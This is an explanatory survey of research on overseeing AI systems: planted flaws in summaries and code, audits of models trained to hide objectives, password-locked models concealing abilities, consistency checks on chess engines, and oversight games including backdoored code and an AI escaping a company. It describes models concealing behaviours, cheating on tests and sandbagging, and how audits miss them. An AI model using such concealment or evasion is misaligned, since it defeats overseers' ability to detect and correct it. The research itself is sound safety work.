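Some researchers plant flaws in work such as a summary or a program and ask an overseer to find them. Others train a hidden behaviour or ability into a model and ask an auditor to discover it. An overseer can read every line of a program, but an auditor can try only a small fraction of the situations in which a model might misbehave.

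### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) planted flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

Contractors wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one. In the misleading one, they tried to include a severe flaw that a reader would take a long time to spot. For instance, they could contradict something the text only implied, or omit an important detail that was easy to overlook. They also wrote down what the flaw was.

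Other contractors then listed every flaw they could find in either the misleading summary, the honest one or one written by a model. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. Half of them saw eight criticisms suggested by a language model.

The suggestions led contractors to list about 50% more criticisms. This alone could mean they had accepted plausible but false suggestions. The planted flaws provided a check, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries could see whether the others had found the intended flaw. They also judged whether each criticism was valid.

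| Misleading summaries | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid criticisms | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each percentage in the first row has a standard error of five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even with help, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws, although they had the full text and came from the same workforce as the authors.

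The suggestions also helped with natural flaws. Contractors found fault with 54% of the model's summaries without suggestions and 78% with them. But nobody knew how many flaws those summaries contained, so Saunders and colleagues could not calculate what share the contractors had caught.

### Bugs hidden in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert hard-to-find bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then checked that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, so the alterations left no obvious trace.

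The researchers used these bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. Unlike the critics in debate experiments, it did not compete against an opponent. They compared it with human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was the shorter length of the human reviews, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

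The models also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, and people who edited CriticGPT's critiques did it less still. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the planted bug, so detections and false alarms tend to rise together. The researchers could adjust CriticGPT to write longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance of detections and false alarms would produce the best training data.

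Contractors also compared critiques of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had caught during routine rating. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases. On planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time.

Planted bugs were harder for people to catch than these natural ones, and more severe on average. But the test set included only natural bugs that somebody had already noticed, so natural bugs may not be easier to catch in general.

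Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs. But CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. A critic can therefore improve on a test of planted flaws partly by ignoring flaws the test doesn't include.

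In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The first contractors had probably missed some natural flaws, but there were no planted flaws to check the critiques against, so some of the second contractors may have accepted false complaints.

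Programming contests allow a stricter test, because test cases show which programs fail even when nobody has noticed the bug. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two model-written programs was correct, and they could not run the code. CriticGPT's predecessor did not help them significantly. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many programs to get a correct one, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the others.

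### Finding the right flaw

An overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore scored two abilities separately: telling sound solutions from flawed ones, and identifying the actual error. They assembled five datasets in which experts had checked or described the errors:

| Dataset | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 95 mathematics and science questions | GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution, and the researchers checked the result |
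| 191 questions from GPQA | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them to fool non-experts |
| 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into correct programs, and test cases confirmed them |
| 319 medical questions | GPT-4 made the mistakes itself |
| 113 questions on law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and experts marked each sentence |

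In tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at recognising flawed solutions to GPQA questions, but much worse at identifying the errors in them. An experiment that recorded only whether models judged a solution to be flawed would have missed this difference.

Experts judged programs far more accurately than medical answers. They were right about 98% of the programs, half of which contained planted bugs. A single clinician was right about 58% of GPT-4's medical answers and described the same error as the reference in 34% of the flawed ones. The gap doesn't show that natural flaws are this much harder to find, because the researchers picked medical questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong, and medical answers can't be tested by running them. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who annotated the dataset agreed with the answer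 key.

The programming dataset also shows why false alarms are hard to count. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each program. Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. An overseer who objected to one of these 323 might have been right, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. Recchia and colleagues excluded these cases from their main analysis.

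### Planted and natural flaws side by side

A fair comparison would keep the task the same and change only the origin of the flaw. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) does this for code that describes digital circuits. Twelve language models reviewed circuit designs. Some designs contained real bugs, which a language model had made while trying to write correct code, and others contained mutants, which are small changes made to correct designs. Simulations determined which designs were faulty, so the set wasn't limited to bugs a person had noticed.

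The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models showed a difference in this direction. A mutant typically changes one visible symbol, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. A benchmark made only of mutants would have understated the reviewers' misses by about a factor of three. The reviewers' larger problem was false alarms. They rejected correct versions of the designs 21 to 22% of the time, and a mutant-only benchmark would not have measured this any better.

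Natural flaws need a reliable reference answer too. Most reviewers at first seemed to miss 30 to 50% of one group of bugs, but errors in the simulations used as the answer key had distorted that result.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of language models that review code changes, reports a much larger difference. The F1 score, which combines missed bugs and false alarms, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real code changes counted. The planted bugs typically affected about five lines, followed well-known patterns and came one at a time, while real bugs had none of these properties. But models also did far worse on large changes of any kind, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting as well as the matched circuits do.

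Reviewers cannot find some natural bugs from the material they receive. Four of the five models found none of the bugs that made programs slow, and the fifth found 4.5%. To notice such a bug, a reviewer may need to know how much data the program will handle, which isn't in the code change. Someone who plants bugs by editing a few lines will rarely produce one like this.

### How a high detection rate can mislead

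Suppose a company plants 100 bugs in its programs and its reviewer finds 90 of them. In other programs, the same reviewer finds 45 natural bugs. The company wants to know how many natural bugs the reviewer missed. If d is the share of natural bugs that the reviewer catches, then:

missed bugs = found bugs × (1 − d) / d

If d is 90%, the same as for the planted bugs, there were 50 natural bugs and the reviewer missed 5. If natural bugs are harder to find and d is only 30%, there were 150 and the reviewer missed 105. In both cases, the company sees that the reviewer found 90 of the 100 planted bugs and 45 natural ones.

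An average detection rate can hide an even worse case. The natural bugs might include 50 that resemble the planted ones and 500 of a kind that the reviewer never notices. The reviewer would still find 45 of these 550. Planting more bugs of the familiar kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the other 500.

### Models with a hidden behaviour

A planted flaw changes how a model behaves, often only in certain situations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of them identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

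Four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests.

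The researchers planted the behaviours by training some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. Many of the models confessed when asked directly, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

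The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system instructions, and in most tests it also had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
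| Chat and many varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many plain texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools used another model to write the varied prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, these techniques gave it no advantage over chat alone. The auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

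Extra evidence could also distract the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. In other cases, the auditor received relevant evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the given tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to programming contests, but the auditor went on asking general questions about coding.

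The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. For models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, it was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it prompted them to produce text similar to those documents.

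The model that favoured Anthropic's staff shows a similar weakness in the design. When the auditor made it write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one copy and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users reflected the model's training data, and a model that picked up the same bias from varied, ordinary training might not give such a clear hint.

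*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found this problem in 33 models with planted behaviours. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after the extra training. Even on unrelated text, the difference revealed what the training had been about. These traces were strong enough to mask those of ordinary chat training. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, provided the model still learns the planted behaviour.

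Every model in the main AuditBench test had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. The auditor also had ten guesses, which the experimenters checked against the answer. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess was right, or whether there was anything to find. Some models may also have had unwanted behaviours from their original training, and the auditor would have received no credit for correctly reporting them.

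The auditor in AuditBench is not clearly less capable than the models it investigates. AuditBench therefore tests an information gap, in which the auditor doesn't know about a behaviour the model was trained to have. It doesn't test whether an overseer could understand the behaviour of a much more capable model.

### Abilities behind a password

A model can also hide an ability, so a developer who tests it for a dangerous one may see poor results and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) planted a gap between what a model can do and what it shows.

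The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a model on good answers to questions that contain a password.
2. They also train it on a much weaker model's answers to the same kind of questions without the password.
3. Other methods, which may not use the password, then try to bring back the good performance.

The model's score with the password serves as the reference. Suppose it solves 60% of programming problems with the password and 10% without. If further training raises its score without the password to 55%, that training has recovered (55 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 90% of the hidden ability. This formula is the same as PGR, except that the starting point is the locked model's own score.

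Training on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU required a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others as well, even when they had different passwords.

Poor examples gave worse results. After training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but did not match its own performance with the password, however many examples it saw. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers and needed no examples. This recovered most of the ability on programming, but on mathematics the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

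These weaknesses matter for superhuman abilities because people could not write good examples and might not recognise correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that training may not reliably reveal abilities that exceed those of the people who provide the examples.

A password is also a simple lock, and a real model's reasons for hiding an ability might depend on its situation in more complicated ways. The researchers had trained the hidden ability directly, too, which may have made it easier to bring out. They tested part of this concern with small models on an artificial task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

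### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

People can plant only flaws they can think of, but a superhuman model might make a mistake that no person would think of. A contractor who breaks a program knows why it no longer works and could explain this to the reviewer. Planted flaws can be hard for the overseer to find, but the overseer can usually understand them once someone points them out.

Letting models plant the flaws only partly removes this limit. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble their natural mistakes. A strong model might invent bugs that no person would, but the experimenters would still need to confirm that they were bugs. Test cases can do this for a program, but if a model changed a research plan in a way no expert understood, nobody could tell whether the change had made the plan worse.

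Success on planted flaws is weak evidence of success on other flaws. The detector that failed on convincing errors in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues had earlier caught planted ones almost perfectly.

Still, a planted flaw can be hard to find even if it is easy to understand, because the reviewer has to search everywhere for something that was put in one place. This is why contractors without help missed 73% of the flaws that their colleagues had planted in summaries. Experimenters can therefore create a difficult test without finding anyone more capable than the overseer.

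Failure on planted flaws can be stronger evidence than success. If an oversight method misses mistakes that ordinary contractors invented, there is little reason to trust it against a more capable model that is trying to hide its mistakes. The argument is weaker for accidental mistakes, because a contractor who looks for bugs that a critic will miss may produce harder ones than a model makes by chance. This caveat does not apply when the planted flaw is simple, such as a changed plus sign.

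## When the model outperforms the expert

Sandwiching works only while experts know more than the model, because the experts' answers or verdicts serve as the reference. On the questions researchers use most often, experts no longer know more than the model.

### Experts below the model

In 2023, Rein and colleagues found that people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of GPQA's science questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of those questions. The five other recent models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. The Diamond questions were chosen partly because experts had agreed with the answer key, so specialists would score higher on them than on the full set.

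Mathematics followed within months. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on a corrected version. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

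### What experimenters lose

Researchers can still use GPQA to score a judge after models outperform the experts, because the people who wrote the questions also supplied the answers. But a model that is right 96% of the time makes few mistakes for overseers to catch. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Astra got about eight wrong, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. Researchers would need about 2,500 questions of the same difficulty to collect 100 mistakes.

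The loss is greater when experts have to grade new work, such as medical advice or a program. An expert who knows less than the model may mark a correct statement as an error. Suppose the model is always right and the expert's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The model will score 90%, while an overseer who overrules it whenever the expert disagrees with it will score 100%. The overseer would then score higher than the model by repeating the expert's mistakes.

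Harder questions also have less reliable answer keys. Epoch AI corrected 12 of roughly 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed seven more, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It also corrected 123 problems in the easier tiers.

### Other sources of a reference answer

One response is to find tasks that are still too hard for the model. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Five models each had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, for over $220,000. Most of the problems are still too hard for the models, but no expert had solved them either, so they don't provide an expert who outperforms the model.

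Epoch could score the attempts only because it required the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People then only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but even this takes expertise. An AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch's staff, who are not Lean specialists, warn that errors may remain. Formalising a proof can also be a huge job. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model may therefore find a correct proof but get no credit because the money runs out before it finishes translating the proof into Lean.

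Researchers can also use forecasts, recording a model's prediction and the overseer's verdict on it, then waiting for the outcome to serve as the reference answer. Nobody has to keep the answer secret, since nobody knows it yet. But the results come slowly, and a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out this second problem. If a model warns that a product will fail and the company cancels the product, nobody will find out whether the warning was right.

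Experimenters can also choose a weaker model. Experts would again outperform an older model, or a new one with little room to reason, like the debaters in Wells and colleagues' study. But the experiment would then test people against the abilities of past models, including their ability to persuade. Limiting reasoning may also weaken some abilities more than others. A model might solve fewer problems but still argue just as fluently, so researchers would have to measure both abilities.

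### Contradictions in a chess engine

Machines already outperform every human in a few fields, most clearly in chess. A person can see who won a game but usually can't tell whether a superhuman engine judged a particular position correctly. Fluri and colleagues looked for errors a person could still recognise, by searching for pairs of judgements that could not both be right.

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the cup without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. In general, the experimenter needs a rule that if the questions stand in relation P, their true answers must stand in relation Q. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

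The researchers applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win), assuming that both sides play perfectly. Its rating should therefore stay almost the same in these cases:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
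|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Severe contradictions were rare but still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. An amateur could see that one of these estimates was badly wrong.

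Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced its consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling with a search that generated new positions from those with the largest contradictions. On rotated and reflected boards, the share of positions whose rating changed by more than 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. An overseer who samples cases at random may therefore miss most of the serious errors that a targeted search would find.

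Consistency checks can expose errors but cannot show that a model is right. If Leela overrated every position with two bishops by the same amount in every orientation, it would still pass the rotation test. The checks also depend on rules that people are sure of. Chess has exact symmetries, and probabilities have to add up, but few such rules apply to a research plan. An overseer might ask for the chance that the plan succeeds within one year and within two, and object if the second is lower, but a model could pass that check and still be wrong about the plan.

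Making a model pass one check may not help with the others. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts, counting a contradiction as strong when it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told the model to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues treat this as only a small piece of evidence, but it is a reason to reserve some checks for testing.

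### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

Overseeing a superhuman system includes finding its mistakes and understanding why it is right when its choice looks strange. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero could not have got its knowledge from human text, whereas the language models in weak-to-strong experiments may have read about the chess puzzles they solved.

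The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. These positions probably depended on something that AlphaZero had learned late. In each, they compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

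Here z⁺ₜ is the internal activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimising it sets most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

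They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier版本 of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games described better than patterns from human games did.

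Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in the human study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles and finally solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers reported percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles follow:

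| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to lure a black pawn forward, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in two out of four, having found none before.

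The gains are encouraging but small, ranging from one to five puzzles per player. The study had no comparison group that attempted the second set without studying AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement could come from easier puzzles or from practice. Schut and colleagues also report that one grandmaster did not seem to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. Because they selected concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, the study provides little evidence about ideas that are hard to teach.

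The AlphaZero experiment shows that people may be able to learn some superhuman knowledge from good examples, even without an explanation in words. But these pupils were among the best players in the world, and they treated AlphaZero's moves as correct. An overseer could learn to predict a system's choices this way and still be unable to tell when they are bad.

### More proofs than anyone can check

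Outside of experiments, mathematicians recently faced a superhuman volume of work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had produced them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all, and major results often take months or years to review.

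Lean reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. A company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By either figure, people still have to judge a large part of the collection by reading it.

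OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

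The 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the collection, are only those that someone had found fault with so far. Nobody can estimate how many errors remain without knowing what proportion reviewers catch. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Those failures would help outsiders judge the model's reliability, which they can't do from a selection of its successes.

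Experts could not understand some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it replied that the result was "a serious hallucination". Here a weaker model was judging a stronger one with no reference answer. It may have caught a false proof or failed to follow a correct one, and we can't tell which from its reply alone.

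Formal checking also leaves out things that reviewers care about. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the idea is new or that the theorem matters. In August, OpenAI released ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts who studied it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

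The collection could still support a useful oversight experiment. OpenAI says it will keep adding formal proofs, so researchers could ask mathematicians for verdicts on unformalised manuscripts now, with and without help from a model, and score those verdicts as Lean proofs or confirmed errors arrive. They would need to follow up every manuscript in the sample, because scoring only the formalised results would leave out the false ones and bias the score.

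### A real gap in one skill

Researchers didn't have to handicap the overseers in these cases. No grandmaster can match AlphaZero by thinking longer or searching the web, and OpenAI's model has produced claimed solutions to problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Nobody planted Leela's contradictions or the sign error either, so they are examples of mistakes a capable system makes on its own.

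But each system outperforms people in one field, and that field has an outside check. The rules determine who won a chess game, which is how people know that AlphaZero is superhuman. A Lean proof lets a mathematician accept a result without following the argument. If a model proposed a strange policy for preventing a financial crisis, people would have no comparable way to tell whether it was a deep insight or a mistake before they had to act on it.

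A chess engine also doesn't produce arguments for its evaluations, even when it gives two different ratings for the same position, as Leela does. A language model caught in a contradiction might produce an argument that the two questions differ in some subtle respect, and the overseer would have to judge whether the argument was sound. Neither Leela nor AlphaZero learned from human approval, so their training didn't reward the misleading habits that Wen, Zhong and colleagues found after RLHF. The mathematical manuscripts are closer to the language model case because they consist of arguments written for people to read, although a suspicious reader can still ask for a formal proof.

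## Reasoning from a small gap to a large one

In most fields, nobody can yet measure how well people oversee a superhuman system, so researchers must infer it from experiments with smaller gaps. Michael (2024) states the usual inference in *Empirical Progress on Debate*: if a protocol lets non-experts supervise an AI with expert-level accuracy, that is evidence that experts could use the same protocol to reach reliable superhuman judgements. For example, if laypeople who judge debates about contract law become as accurate as lawyers, then lawyers who judge debates about questions too hard for any lawyer might be right more often than any unaided person.

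### What the inference assumes

The inference assumes that non-experts have reached expert level, which researchers have only partly shown. In the first sandwiching experiment, people with a model's help closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the experts. In debates about a story the judges could not read, judges came much closer to the accuracy of someone who had read it. But Michael calls such a judge a proxy for a non-expert, which researchers use because repeatable tests with real non-experts are hard to design. He also says that when Google DeepMind tested debate with a weaker model as judge and no hidden text, the results were not positive.

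The inference also assumes that a protocol which helps beginners will help people who start out more skilled. This may fail, because a protocol that mainly passes on what experts already know will stop helping at expert level, just as a good textbook can bring a student close to expert level but teaches nothing to the expert who wrote it. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale, when quotations that had helped newcomers check facts no longer helped more practised raters. A more informative experiment would test one protocol on beginners, graduates and specialists, and measure whether the gain shrinks as the overseers improve.

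Another assumption is that a superhuman model could explain itself to an expert about as well as an expert can to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, doubt that even experts can always explain themselves to laypeople. They think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument a layperson could verify step by step. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts from long experience rather than from any argument based on simpler principles. A superhuman model's concepts could be further from an expert's than an expert's are from a layperson's.

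Finally, an overseer with expert-level accuracy may not be reliable enough. One who is right 90% of the time may do well in an experiment and still approve many dangerous plans. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about a new debate protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes recommends asking whether well-trained judges reach the correct answer with very high reliability. Studies that only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each example has to be cheap and shallow.

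### One generation supervises the next

Another plan, called bootstrapping, is meant to avoid large capability gaps between overseer and model. People first align a model only slightly more capable than they are, then use it to align a somewhat more capable one, which helps align the next, and so on.

Burns and colleagues tested whether intermediate models could help bridge a large gap, using their chess puzzles, where a small supervisor had taught a slightly larger student quite well but a much larger one badly. They placed two models between the smallest and the largest. Each model trained on the labels of the one before it, then labelled puzzles for the next. The final student recovered more of the performance gap than one trained directly on the smallest model's labels, and the largest students benefited most.

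In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, the task most like the training of real chatbots. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because on these tasks students had not recovered a smaller share of the gap when it was wider. Dividing a large gap into small ones helps only if the small ones are easier to cross, and in reward modelling students had recovered little of the gap even when they were close in size to their supervisors.

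A long chain also has more steps at which alignment can fail. Suppose each generation aligns the next with probability p, successes are independent, and nobody can repair a failure later. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then pⁿ. With ten steps, a success rate of 95% per step gives about 60% overall, and 99% gives about 90%. To be 99% sure of the whole chain, developers would need a success rate of about 99.9% at every step.

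These assumptions could make the estimate too pessimistic. Developers might notice a failure and go back to an earlier model. If the same rare circumstance caused every failure, ten steps might be barely riskier than one. But p might not stay the same, since later generations could be harder to supervise. The people at the start of the chain would also have more and more trouble telling whether a failure had occurred.

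### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate p and how it changes with the size of the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other, here called the opponent, tries to defeat the oversight. Every model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. The ratings predict the result of a game:

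P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on the comparison website Chatbot Arena. They then estimated how quickly models improve in each role as that rating rises. Their formula allows for models too weak to play at all and for games, such as noughts and crosses, in which extra intelligence eventually stops helping.

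| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one player who is secretly their enemy | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
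| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. It is much higher than the estimates for the other games, but random players almost never win those. In all four games, estimated success generally falls as the gap grows.

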